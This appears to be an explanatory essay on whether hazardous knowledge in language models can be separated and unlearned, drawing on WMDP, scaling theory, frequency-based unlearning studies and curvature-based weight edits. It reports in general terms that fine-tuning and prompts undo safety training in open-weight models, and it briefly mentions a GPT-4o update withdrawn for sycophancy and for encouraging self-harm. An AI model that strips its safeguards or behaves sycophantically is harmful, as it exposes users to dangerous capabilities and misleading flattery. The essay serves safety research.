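# Whether dangerous knowledge in language models is separable, and the limits of unlearning it

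## What it means for a model to know something dangerous, and to lose it

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Along with grammar, arithmetic and cooking, it learns some information that could help a person do serious harm, such as making a biological or chemical weapon or breaking into computer systems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by more than 100 independent experts, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

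Most safeguards leave dangerous knowledge in the model and try to keep it out of the model's outputs. Unlearning tries to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from the start. Whether that can work depends on how the model stores the knowledge. If dangerous knowledge is separable, it sits in parts of the network that other abilities do not need, and a developer could in principle remove it. If it is entangled, it shares weights, representations or premises with abilities worth keeping, and removing it means losing some of those abilities too.

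### Weights, training and loss

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, which is a number called a weight. A small model may have tens of millions of weights and a larger one many billions, and they stay fixed while people use the model. When text goes in, each layer uses the previous layer's output to compute a new set of numbers, called activations, which are gone once the computation ends. The weights don't store facts as readable sentences. A model "knows" the capital of Canada in the sense that, given the question, its weights produce activations that lead to a high probability for "Ottawa".

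The weights get their values in training. Developers first split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and by far the most expensive stage, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, across trillions of tokens. After every batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the true tokens slightly more probable. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) brings together evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to make a model hold a conversation, improve at some task, or decline certain requests.

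The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. For a text of T tokens it is

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token | all the tokens before it),

where the sum runs over the tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Because the logarithm is the natural one, the unit is the nat. A model that gives "Ottawa" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11 nats on that token. If the probability falls to 0.01, the loss rises to 4.6 nats. Small changes matter when they apply to all text. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, a study from the AI company Reflection, allowed their unlearned models a rise of at most 0.05 nats on general text, which means roughly 5 per cent less probability, on a geometric average, for each true next token.

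An unlearning method uses a forget set, which contains the knowledge to be removed, and a retain set, on which the model should perform as well as before. Typically, the method makes the model worse on the forget set while a second term in the loss preserves its performance on the retain set. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines the ideal outcome as the model a developer would get by retraining from scratch on everything except the forget set. It calls that model's distribution over possible answers p* and describes unlearning as the search for a distribution as close to p* as possible. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so almost nobody can afford to produce p* for comparison.

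### Refusal, suppression and removal

Suppose three models all fail to name the capital of Canada. The first still knows the answer but politely declines to give it, because it was fine-tuned to decline. The second has had the knowledge suppressed, so it answers with Toronto or gibberish even though its weights still contain the right answer. The third has had the knowledge removed from its weights, so relearning it would take about as much training as learning it the first time. None of the three gives the user the answer, and the reply alone is a poor guide to what a model's weights contain.

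Proud and Fram trained two versions of an open model to refuse questions about geography, a harmless subject, and both refused all 159 test questions. In a different format, a smaller model supplied candidate answers. When the true answer was among them, the same two models picked it 90.8 per cent of the time, compared with 96.2 per cent for the original model. These figures deserve some caution, because the smaller model did about as well by itself over the full 159 questions. Still, the researchers could tell very little from the refusals about what the models knew.

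Writers on unlearning draw these lines in different places. Ren and colleagues sort methods by what each method aims at, and they count refusal training as one kind of suppression. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) puts an intermediate level between suppressed behaviour and true forgetting, in which the knowledge is weaker but partly recoverable, and concludes that true forgetting in large models remains an open challenge. It seems right to measure that middle level by the effort needed to recover the knowledge, since there is no sharp point at which knowledge disappears. In a relearning test, researchers do this by training the unlearned model further and measuring how much knowledge returns and how much training that takes.

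The formal definition also has a gap. It compares two models' answers and does not mention weights, and Ren and colleagues accept methods that change only the model's input text. A developer could therefore match p* on every question anyone asks while leaving the knowledge in the weights.

Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may require removing knowledge from a model, whereas filtering out harmful knowledge may require only suppressing it. This is reasonable for a model that stays on its developer's servers, where the company can screen questions and answers, watch for misuse, and withdraw the model if problems emerge. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found it sycophantic and prone to encourage self-harm.

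It is much less reasonable for an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and train further. Users can switch off any external filter, and nobody can recall the copies. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than three million downloads a month, for which no such reversal was possible. Users can also undo the effects of fine-tuning by changing the weights. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), notes that protections added after pretraining can often be undone with few resources. Proud and Fram explain that stripping out refusal exposes capabilities that are still in the parameters. If the capabilities themselves had been removed, there would be little left to expose.

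The stakes are growing because open models are close behind the best proprietary systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts the lag at only several months. Even removal would not give absolute protection, since someone with enough data and computing power can always teach a model the missing material or train a new one. A developer can only hope to make that require a lot of both, which is why the definition of removal refers to how much it takes to relearn the material.

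### The WMDP benchmark

Researchers need a way to measure hazardous knowledge without publishing it. The standard test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, built WMDP in 2024 with the data company Scale AI and a consortium of more than twenty academic institutions, technical consultants and industry partners. The first release had 4,157 questions, according to the Center's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*. The version in the paper of the same name, by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), has 3,668 questions and cost over $200,000 to develop.

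WMDP's questions test hazardous knowledge only by proxy. Li and colleagues arrange knowledge by how hazardous it is, from schoolbook material, such as what mitochondria do in a cell, to usable instructions for a weapon. The questions come from between these extremes. Each covers something a person would have to understand before the hazardous knowledge (a precursor), something on the same topic but outside its sensitive part (a neighbour), or one piece of something that is harmful only as a whole (a component). Li and colleagues also favoured offensive over defensive knowledge, because a model that lost biosafety protocols along with the rest would be worse for everyone.

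Specialists wrote the questions from threat models, which are descriptions of where an attacker might want help, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The team removed anything a domain expert flagged as sensitive. In biology and chemistry, two more experts reviewed every question. Lawyers advised on compliance with US export controls.

The design rests on a bet that unlearning which reaches the proxy will also reach the real thing. The Center for AI Safety reported some support for it: in its experiments, unlearning the public material also removed knowledge that the team had tested with hazardous questions it kept private. Li and colleagues are careful about what a score means. In their view a low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge for misuse, while a high score does not show that it is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows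 into a working sequence of steps. (How far even the low score can be trusted is a matter of dispute.)

WMDP was designed both to measure hazardous knowledge and to serve as a target for unlearning it. The same paper introduced RMU, an unlearning method that disturbs a model's activations on hazardous text. Li and colleagues presented RMU as removing hazardous knowledge, but a year later Ren and colleagues classified it as suppression. Only evidence about the weights could settle which description is right.

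### Facts, bodies of knowledge and capabilities

"Knowledge" covers several kinds of things, some of which might be easier to remove from a model than others. That Ottawa is the capital of Canada is a fact, and a model could lose it without much consequence. The world of Pokémon is a body of knowledge, made up of thousands of facts that support one another and have few ties to anything else. Writing working programs in Perl is a capability, which can't be reduced to a list of facts and is closely related to programming in other languages. Proud and Fram tested their models' Perl by running the programs, and they accepted an edit as selective only if success in Python and Bash dropped by less than ten percentage points.

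Most early work on unlearning dealt with fact-like knowledge. It grew out of privacy law, where somebody asks a company to delete particular records and those records are the forget set. There is no such list for dangerous knowledge, so Li and colleagues had to treat their forget set as a sample and hope that the effect would spread to hazardous material outside it. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that the limits of unlearning are particularly severe when the aim is to control a capability, because a model may rebuild the capability from harmless knowledge that it kept.

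### The separability argument

Stephen Casper of MIT, lead author of the 2026 paper on open-weight models, argued in a December 2023 LessWrong post that developers should make models know only what their intended use requires. In the post, *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs*, written under the username scasper, he noted that safety training kept failing. Users found prompts that got round it, and small amounts of fine-tuning undid it, which suggested to him that fine-tuning puts only "a thin wrapper around general-purpose mechanisms". He wanted deeper methods. A model made safe against bioterrorism should fail a test of the hazardous knowledge, even under attack or after some further training, but still pass a secondary-school biology exam.

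Casper's post originally listed two kinds of things to remove from a model: facts, and tendencies such as dishonesty. Thomas Kwa replied that GPT-4's coding knowledge fit neither category but still seemed removable, and Casper added skills as a third.

A commenter called Gabe M put the hopeful view most directly, suggesting that a model's knowledge of bioweapons might form a fairly small cluster that a developer could separate cleanly from other advanced biology. He added that this depends on how far general knowledge is dual-use, serving both legitimate and harmful ends. Another commenter, aog, thought the field was working on the easy case, in which the hazard lies in particular documents that a developer can leave out of the training text. The harder case is knowledge "synthesized from many datapoints which are individually innocuous", such as biology and computer science textbooks. RogerDearnaley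 pointed to laboratory skills that are equally useful for making vaccines and weapons. One of the risks Casper himself listed is that models can probably learn to do bad things from benign-looking data.

Nobody in that thread set out the hopeful view as a complete argument. What follows is a reconstruction, which makes explicit what would have to be true for it to succeed:

1. Dangerous knowledge is rare.
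2. What is rarely used has its own place in the weights.
3. Dangerous knowledge does not rest on ordinary skills, and a model cannot rebuild it from them.
4. A developer can take it out, and it stays out.
5. Tests can confirm that it has gone.

If all five hold, a developer can remove dangerous knowledge from a model, keep nearly everything else, and have good grounds for claiming both before releasing the weights.

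The premises are more independent than they look. The first is true and the second false if the material is rare in the training text but ends up in weights that the model uses for everything. A model might also store weapons literature in separate weights from general microbiology. Deleting those weights would then remove the literature completely, but the model might still work out some of it from the microbiology. This is aog's worry, and it counts against the third premise but not the first two. The fourth could fail simply because current tools are too imprecise, which better tools might fix. It could also hold without the second if a developer kept the material out of training and so had nothing to find and remove.

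The fifth premise matters for a different reason. If it is false, the knowledge may be gone, but a developer deciding whether to publish the weights cannot tell that model from one that has only stopped giving the answers.

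## In what sense dangerous knowledge is rare

The first premise of the separability argument, that dangerous knowledge is rare, can mean at least three things. The knowledge may seldom appear in the training text. People may seldom ask a model for it. Or the computation that produces it may seldom run inside the network, whatever the text is about. The argument needs rarity in computation, because its next premise concerns parts of the network that are used for little else. Researchers mostly measure rarity in text, which is much easier to measure.

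Standard software licences are common in training text but rare in use, because they appear there in a great many copies but few people ask a chatbot to recite one. The sum 2534 + 7261 may appear nowhere in the training text, but a model that can add gets the answer with the same computation it uses for other sums. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) give that sum in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* as a case where memorising answers would be highly inefficient.

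How often something appears in text is also a weak guide to how often people look it up when the facts are ordinary. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compares how often the names of people, companies and other things occur in 200,000 English Wikipedia articles with how many views their own Wikipedia pages had in 2024. The correlation is only about 0.34. Page views measure human curiosity and are a rough proxy for what people ask a model, but the correlation is too weak to infer rarity in use from rarity in text, or the reverse.

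Dangerous knowledge is probably rare in text where it amounts to usable instructions, and less rare towards the schoolbook end of Li and colleagues' scale. It is probably also rare in use, since few people ever want it. Few users would therefore miss it if it were removed, but its rarity in use does little to reduce the danger, because one determined user is enough to cause harm. It is much harder to establish whether the knowledge is rare in computation, and the main theory connecting frequency to what a network learns only partly answers that question.

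### The quantization model

Larger models trained on more text have a lower loss. The improvement follows a power law, which researchers call a scaling law. Every tenfold increase in size shrinks the reducible part of the loss by the same proportion. But particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly as models grow. Michaud and colleagues proposed one explanation for both patterns.

They suppose that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it. Some quanta help with more predictions than others, and an ideally trained network learns them in order of usefulness, so a bigger network simply gets further down the list. Finally, the frequencies follow a power law. The k-th quantum on the list helps with a randomly chosen prediction with probability

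p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1),

where α is a positive number that sets how steeply frequency falls, and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over every k, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose each prediction needs one quantum, and has a loss of b if the network lacks that quantum and a if it has it. A network with the first n quanta then has an average loss of about

L_n ≈ a + [(b − a) / (α ζ(α+1))] × n^−α.

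The second term is the total frequency of everything the network has yet to learn, multiplied by the loss each miss adds. If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to the number of weights N, and the reducible loss falls as N^−α. If learning a quantum takes a fixed number of examples, a quantum half as frequent takes twice as much text to learn, and the reducible loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)), where D is the amount of training data. The curve is smooth because it averages over a very large number of small jumps.

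On this account, a model ten times as large has ten times as many quanta. Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083 in a family of open language models, which means that a tenfold increase in size reduces the reducible loss by only about 17 per cent. Most of what the larger model gains is rare material that barely affects its average performance. If dangerous knowledge is near the end of the list, small models lack it and large ones acquire it with little change in loss.

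### What average loss hides

Suppose a model has 1,000 skills whose frequency is proportional to 1/rank, and each prediction uses exactly one skill. The sum of 1/k from 1 to 1,000 is about 7.49, so the most common skill accounts for 1/7.49 of all uses, or 13.4 per cent, and the rarest for a thousandth of that, about 0.013 per cent. Suppose also that deleting a skill raises the loss by 5 nats on every prediction that would have used it, which makes the true next token about 150 times less probable. Deleting the most common skill then raises average loss by 0.67 nats, which would ruin the model, while deleting the rarest raises it by less than 0.0007 nats.

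In this example, a model could lose all of its 72 rarest skills and stay within Proud and Fram's limit of 0.05 nats. Some of those skills might be dangerous, while others might involve diagnosing an uncommon disease or knowing the grammar of a small language. Average loss is a good check that a model still works in general, but it provides almost no evidence that rare knowledge is gone or that other rare knowledge has survived.

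The example is deliberately crude, but a more accurate exponent would hardly change the conclusion. The measured α implies a slightly steeper one, which gives the rarest of the 1,000 skills a little under 0.01 per cent of uses. The assumption that each prediction uses a single skill matters much more. Under that assumption, a skill is as rare in the model's computation as it is in text, because it runs only on text that requires it. If predictions use several skills together, a passage on an obscure subject may use one rare skill and many common ones.

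### The evidence since 2023

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial dataset of 500 small puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. In each puzzle, a network had to determine whether the number of ones at certain positions in a string of bits was odd or even. Networks learned the puzzles roughly from most to least frequent. They learned each one abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly.

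The results were less tidy in real language models. In the Pythia models, a family of open models of different sizes trained on the same data, loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues call the tokens in this larger group polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on many genes, and infer that several quanta contribute to each. They acknowledge that there may be no discrete units at all, and say that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

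They also searched for quanta in the smallest Pythia model by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how training on each would change the weights. Many groups made sense, including one made up of cases where the model continued a numerical sequence. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, while the theory predicts −1.08, and the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. This supports the theory weakly, and only for common skills, because all 10,000 tokens were ones that a very small model already predicted confidently and correctly. A skill as rare as the last one in the example above would appear about once in a sample that size.

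Later theory has strengthened the case for the quantization model on parity puzzles. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) derives the same exponents from a simplified network whose learning can be solved exactly. With one number fitted to the first skill a real network learned, its equations predicted when that network would learn the next four. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of weights, but usually underestimates how fast it falls during training.

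A rival explanation of scaling laws does not require the frequencies to follow a power law. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) starts from the observation that language models represent more things than they have dimensions, so the representations overlap. In the paper's toy model, when the overlap is strong, loss falls in inverse proportion to the network's width across a wide range of frequency distributions. Four families of open models fitted this prediction. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), gives the fitted exponent as 0.91, compared with 1 for exact inverse proportion, and cautions that the measurements concern the model's output layer and do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

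This matters for the separability argument, since the scaling law is the most impressive thing the quantization model explains. If overlap explains it equally well, the law is no longer much evidence for a list of discrete skills. The two accounts also suggest different pictures of rare knowledge. In the quantization model a large network adds it as a new unit, whereas under strong superposition the network already represents it, faintly and mixed with everything else. (Where rare knowledge actually sits in the weights is a separate empirical question.)

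There is also evidence against the idea that learning is all-or-nothing. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports that networks gradually build internal features for a task before they suddenly master it. A network can therefore have part of a skill long before its performance jumps, and a performance test during that period would miss it.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) explains the order in which a network learns skills by a ratio, p/κ, rather than by frequency alone. Here p is how often examples require a skill, and κ is how hard the skill is to learn given the skills the network already has. On 64 parity tasks of equal difficulty, the network learned the more frequent ones earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning. When tasks built on one another, the order also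 depended on what the network had already learned. A network can therefore learn a rare skill early if the skill is easy to learn from common ones. Minniti and colleagues have not yet tested this on language models, but if it holds there, low frequency alone does not imply that a model learns a dangerous skill late or badly.

### Frequency and the difficulty of unlearning

If rare knowledge is less strongly encoded in a model's weights than common knowledge, it should be easier to unlearn. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) first tested this on fictional people. They generated 10,000 biographies, each with details such as a birthday, a university and an employer, and 60,000 questions and answers about them. A sixth of the people appeared ten times as often as the rest. They then trained four small models, with 20 to 210 million weights, from scratch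 on all of the biographies and on the questions about half of the people. After training, the models could answer about 80 per cent of the unseen questions about the other half.

The researchers then tried three unlearning methods. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to lower the probability of the right answer. SimNPO treats the right answer as an undesirable response. The third method trains the model to reply "I don't know". All three used only the questions and answers, not the biographies, so the researchers could check whether unlearning also affected the same facts as they appeared in the biographies.

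In the 20-million-weight model, after gradient ascent on people's employers, accuracy on the targeted questions fell well below 20 per cent for frequent and infrequent people alike. But when the model had to complete a biography, it kept about 20 percentage points more accuracy for the frequent people, a difference that a developer who tested only the targeted questions would have missed. SimNPO gave a similar pattern. After refusal training, accuracy on biography completion never fell below 98 per cent for either group, so the model had learned a new reply but kept nearly all of the facts.

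Larger models did worse in one respect, because the gap between how thoroughly a model stopped answering questions and how much of the biographies it could still complete widened with size. The largest model had only 210 million weights, tiny by current standards, so this trend is suggestive at most. Another limitation is that the extra copies of a frequent person's biography used newly drawn sentence templates. That person therefore appeared in more wordings as well as more often, and the two effects cannot be separated in this experiment.

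For real facts, Krishnan and colleagues used OLMo-7B, an open model whose training text is public and searchable. They took questions about capital cities, book authors and assorted Wikipedia facts, and counted how often the two halves of each fact, such as a country and its capital, appeared close together in the training text. They then made the model unlearn 100 facts from either the most or the least frequent third, and used the middle third as the retain set. Typical facts in the most frequent third appeared at least 100 times as often as those in the least frequent third.

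Frequent facts were harder to unlearn than infrequent ones in all three collections. For the same damage to the model's other abilities, its written answers to reworded questions deteriorated less for frequent facts. A second measure presents a question with an answer and compares the probabilities the model gives to "True" and "False". For frequent facts, this measure stayed above 99 per cent of its starting value even where the written answers deteriorated. It fell further for infrequent facts.

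The same mismatch appeared in the tests of what the model was supposed to keep. The model got worse at writing answers to unrelated questions, most of all when the prompt contained no worked examples. But its scores did not drop on shortened versions of two standard multiple-choice tests, which depend on the probabilities of given options. So a developer who relies on written answers may overestimate how much a model has forgotten, and one who relies on probabilities may miss damage that users would notice immediately.

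*Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, first posted in February 2026) scored the salience of facts, meaning how prominent they are in the world, by counting the Wikipedia language editions and sister sites that link to each fact's subject and object. These scores agreed well with a large language model's ratings of prominence. The study then compared an 8-billion-weight Llama model as released with a copy fine-tuned on all 28,600 questions in the study's benchmark. The table gives results for facts about cities, as ranges across three unlearning methods. The scores in the table run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the wording of the model's answer matches that of the correct one.

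| Model | Facts unlearned | Forget set, before | Forget set, after | Retain set, before | Retain set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | Rare | 0.69 | 0.45–0.48 | 0.87 | 0.72–0.79 |
| As released | Popular | 0.77 | 0.91–0.92 | 0.87 | 0.86–0.89 |
| Fine-tuned | Rare | 0.99 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.99 | 0.93–0.99 |
| Fine-tuned | Popular | 0.94 | 0.21–0.36 | 0.99 | 0.73–0.85 |

In the released model, attempts to unlearn popular facts improved the answers. Borisiuk and colleagues suggest that the procedure acted as further training on familiar material. This is strange, since the methods are designed to do the opposite, and it needs repeating on other subjects, although they report the same broad patterns in a second model, Gemma-7B. Their summary, that popular facts are harder to erase, fits the released model but doesn't quite fit the fine-tuned one, where scores on popular facts fell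 further than scores on rare ones under every method. In the fine-tuned model, unlearning popular facts also did much more damage to the other facts about cities than unlearning rare ones did.

Dangerous knowledge mostly comes from pretraining, so the released model is the better guide to it. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found a similar divide in models that handle images as well as text. Unlearning removed invented people and landmarks, which researchers had added by fine-tuning, much faster than real ones learned in pretraining. Even for rare facts, the results from the released Llama model are only modestly encouraging. Unlearning lowered its score on them by about a third, but also lowered its score on facts it was meant to keep by 9 to 18 per cent.

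The two frequency studies together make it fairly likely that knowledge is easier to unlearn when it is rare in text. Both deal almost entirely with single facts that pair a name with a city or an employer. A model that loses one such fact usually cannot work it out from the others.

### Rare combinations of common facts

A dangerous capability may instead consist of facts that each appear in ordinary textbooks, put together in an order that hardly anyone writes down. A thousand common facts can form more than 166 million different sets of three, so nearly all of those sets will be missing from any body of text, however often each fact appears in it. Li and colleagues allowed for this with WMDP's component questions.

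Theories of how networks learn readily allow for such cases. Minniti and colleagues expect language models to build rare, specialised skills, such as finding a particular kind of mistake in a computer program, out of routines that they use all the time. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) describes a strong dependence of this kind in small networks, which had to solve a puzzle that combined four simpler ones. The combined puzzle was learned by 27 of 40 networks when the training data included all five puzzles, but by none of the 40 when they trained on it alone, even after two billion examples. The researchers call the task fairly contrived, but it is a clear case of a narrow skill that networks learned only by way of more general ones.

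The result also leaves some room for the hopeful view, because the networks that succeeded had trained on the combined puzzle as well as its parts. The experiment therefore does not show that knowing the parts is enough. Knowledge of which facts to combine, and how, may itself be rare, and perhaps a developer could remove it and leave the facts in place. This would help only if the model could not work out the combination again. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) gives a small reason for doubt. It tested facts that appear in just one Wikipedia article, and a model retrained without the article could still predict some of them, presumably from shared knowledge or a similar article.

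We can't infer how common the parts of a dangerous capability are from how often it appears in text or how often people ask for it. A capability could be extremely rare by both measures and still use the same computation the model uses to help with chemistry homework.

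## Whether rarely used knowledge has its own place in the weights

The second premise of the separability argument is that knowledge a model rarely uses has its own place in the weights. That place could be a set of parts that a developer can delete, such as some of the neurons, the units that make up each layer. It could also be a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and one skill depends on the sum of their activations while another depends on the difference. Each skill has its own direction, but both depend on both neurons, so deleting either neuron damages both skills. An edit that sets the sum to zero and leaves the difference unchanged removes only the first skill.

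In either sense, knowledge has its own place only if it is concentrated in part of the weights and other knowledge doesn't depend on that same part. A piece of dangerous knowledge that depends mostly on ten layers fails this condition if ordinary chemistry depends on the same ten.

### Loss curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, provide the best evidence so far for rarely used directions. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, and their method relies on curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Training has already brought the loss close to a low point, so for a small change of size s along some direction,

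rise in loss ≈ ½ × c × s²,

where c is the curvature along that direction. With s = 0.1, a curvature of 100 means a rise of 0.5 nats, and a curvature of 1 means a rise of 0.005.

Earlier research had linked memorisation to high curvature. If a model has memorised a passage exactly, a small change to the weights involved sharply raises the loss on that passage. General rules that help with thousands of passages usually tolerate small changes better. Merullo and colleagues averaged curvature over a large sample of text, which reverses this pattern, so they looked for memorised text in the flattest directions rather than the steepest.

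Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 items, and each item has a curvature of 100 along its own direction and zero along the other items' directions. The average curvature along any one of these directions is 0.1, because only one item contributes. Now suppose all 1,000 items also have a curvature of 1 along a shared direction, so the average there is 1. The shared direction then has ten times the average curvature of any item's own direction, even though each item's curvature is a hundred times higher along its own direction than along the shared one.

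Average curvature is therefore roughly the share of text that uses a direction, multiplied by how strongly that text depends on it. Low average curvature is close to rarity in computation, the kind of rarity the separability argument needs, but a direction can also have low average curvature if a lot of text depends on it very slightly, or if no text uses it at all.

### Splitting a weight matrix

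Calculating every curvature exactly would take one number for each pair of weights, or about 5 × 10^19 numbers for a model with seven billion weights. Merullo and colleagues instead used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats each weight matrix separately. A weight matrix turns a set of incoming activations into a set of outgoing ones. For each matrix, K-FAC uses one summary of which patterns of incoming activations are strongest and another of which patterns of outgoing activations affect the loss most. Both summaries were collected while the model processed about 20 million tokens of text.

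Let the incoming patterns be v_j, with strengths μ_j, and the outgoing patterns u_i, with sensitivities λ_i. Each pair of patterns defines one component of the matrix, the part that turns v_j into u_i, and its average curvature is approximately

c_ij ≈ λ_i × μ_j.

The matrix is the sum of these components, W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j is the amount of each component in the matrix. A component has low curvature if its incoming pattern is weak or uncommon, if its outgoing pattern barely affects the loss, or both. Each component has the same dimensions as the matrix, so it usually involves all of the layer's neurons.

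Merullo and colleagues applied this to OLMo-2 7B, a newer relative of OLMo-7B, using passages that the model could recite word for word. At one layer, the flattest half of the directions had 23.1 per cent higher activation on memorised text than on ordinary text, while the steepest tenth had 26 per cent higher activation on ordinary text. Both kinds of text activated both groups of directions, so the differences were of degree.

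### Removing the flat directions

The researchers then deleted the flattest components from some of the matrices in three layers, keeping the components that made up 60 per cent of the total curvature. The table shows the model's percentage scores before and after the deletion.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting passages from the training text | 99.9 | 3.4 |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 |
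| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 |
| School maths word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Questions about people and things, from memory | 80.7 | 59.8 |
| Trivia, from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| Trivia, with the relevant article supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| Science questions, with a relevant fact supplied | 88.8 | 89.4 |
| Logical deduction about three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 |
| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |

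The comparison is clearest on trivia questions, where the edited model's score fell by 13 percentage points when it had to answer from memory, but by only 4 when it could look up the answer in an article. The edit also damaged the model's arithmetic more than its reasoning. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original, but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

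The quotations are good evidence for the premise. Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method that trains on examples of the text it should remove. BalancedSubnet cut recitation of training passages to 6.0 per cent, but the model could still recite 60.0 per cent of the quotations, which were not among its examples. The curvature edit worked much better on the quotations, as expected if memorised texts use similar parts of the weights. It still relied on some examples, because the researchers used memorised passages to choose which layers to edit. Curvature is also not the only way to find these directions. Deleting the weakest components of certain matrices, without using any text, reduced recitation about as well, to 3.0 per cent for passages and 17.5 per cent for quotations.

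The result was even clearer in an image classifier. The researchers trained it with random labels on a tenth of its pictures, which it could learn only by memorising them. Before the edit, it gave the random label for 81.6 per cent of these pictures and the true label for 10.5 per cent. Afterwards, it gave the random label for 3.5 per cent and the true label for 66.5 per cent. Its accuracy on new pictures also rose, from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. Separate storage is most likely for random labels, because they have no connection to anything else in the training data.

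Networks contain rarely used structure, and researchers can find much of it without knowing what it is for. But useful skills such as arithmetic also depend on it. Merullo and colleagues don't know whether the model had memorised its sums or had learned precise calculations that few other tasks need, but deleting these directions removes the arithmetic in either case.

The flat directions also matter for harmless rare facts. After the edit, the model lost 78 per cent of its accuracy at naming companies' chief executives, while its accuracy at naming countries' largest cities hardly changed. Across 26 types of fact, the less common ones generally suffered more, although the frequency ranking was rough and came from an earlier OLMo model. Average curvature reflects how much a model uses a direction, whatever its subject, so a developer can't use it to separate rarely used directions that concern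 weapons from those that concern uncommon diseases.

The edit was fairly destructive overall. It raised perplexity (e to the power of the loss) on general text from 19.04 to 22.84. This means the loss rose by about 0.18 nats, more than three times the limit that Proud and Fram set for their unlearned models.

Merullo and colleagues did not test hazardous knowledge. Their closest results come from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam on ordinary subjects, where biology fell from 47.8 to 45.3 per cent and chemistry from 16.3 to 12.0 per cent. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so the initial chemistry score was not far above chance. A dangerous capability would presumably decline about as much as fact recall did if it consists mainly of rare facts, but most of it would probably remain if it consists mainly of reasoning from common facts. Merullo and colleagues also do not claim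 to have fully removed any memories, and they expect memorised text to resurface if someone trains the model further.

### Skills and neurons

The study of narrow AI by Michaud and colleagues, in which small networks learned a combined puzzle only by way of its simpler parts, also tested whether skills have their own neurons. The researchers trained networks on two families of puzzles, each with three simple puzzles and one that combined them. They then measured how much a network's performance on the first combined puzzle depended on each neuron, deleted the least important neurons, and briefly trained the network on that puzzle to repair the damage. If the two families used different neurons, deleting as many as the network could lose while still solving the first combined puzzle would destroy its ability to solve the second.

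In many networks it didn't, and the researchers could still recover some of the ability to solve the second combined puzzle. The outcome depended heavily on the random seed, which determines such things as a network's starting weights. In some networks the two families were separate enough that the deletion reliably removed the second puzzle. Whether two skills share neurons can therefore be an accident of training, and the premise could hold for one model and fail for another trained on the same data. (Extra training that penalised the use of many neurons made the skills much easier to separate, but it did so by changing where the network kept them.)

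Merullo and colleagues also found that, in their image classifiers, the difference between memorised and ordinary pictures was usually sharper when training had penalised large weights more heavily.

Michaud and colleagues then tried to delete parts of a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B, while keeping its ability to predict Python code. They deleted the parts that seemed to matter least to Python, trained the model on Python, and compared the result with a model that had lost the same number of parts at random. The two did equally well. If the model had one set of neurons for Python and another for everything else, choosing which parts to delete carefully should have worked better than choosing them at random.

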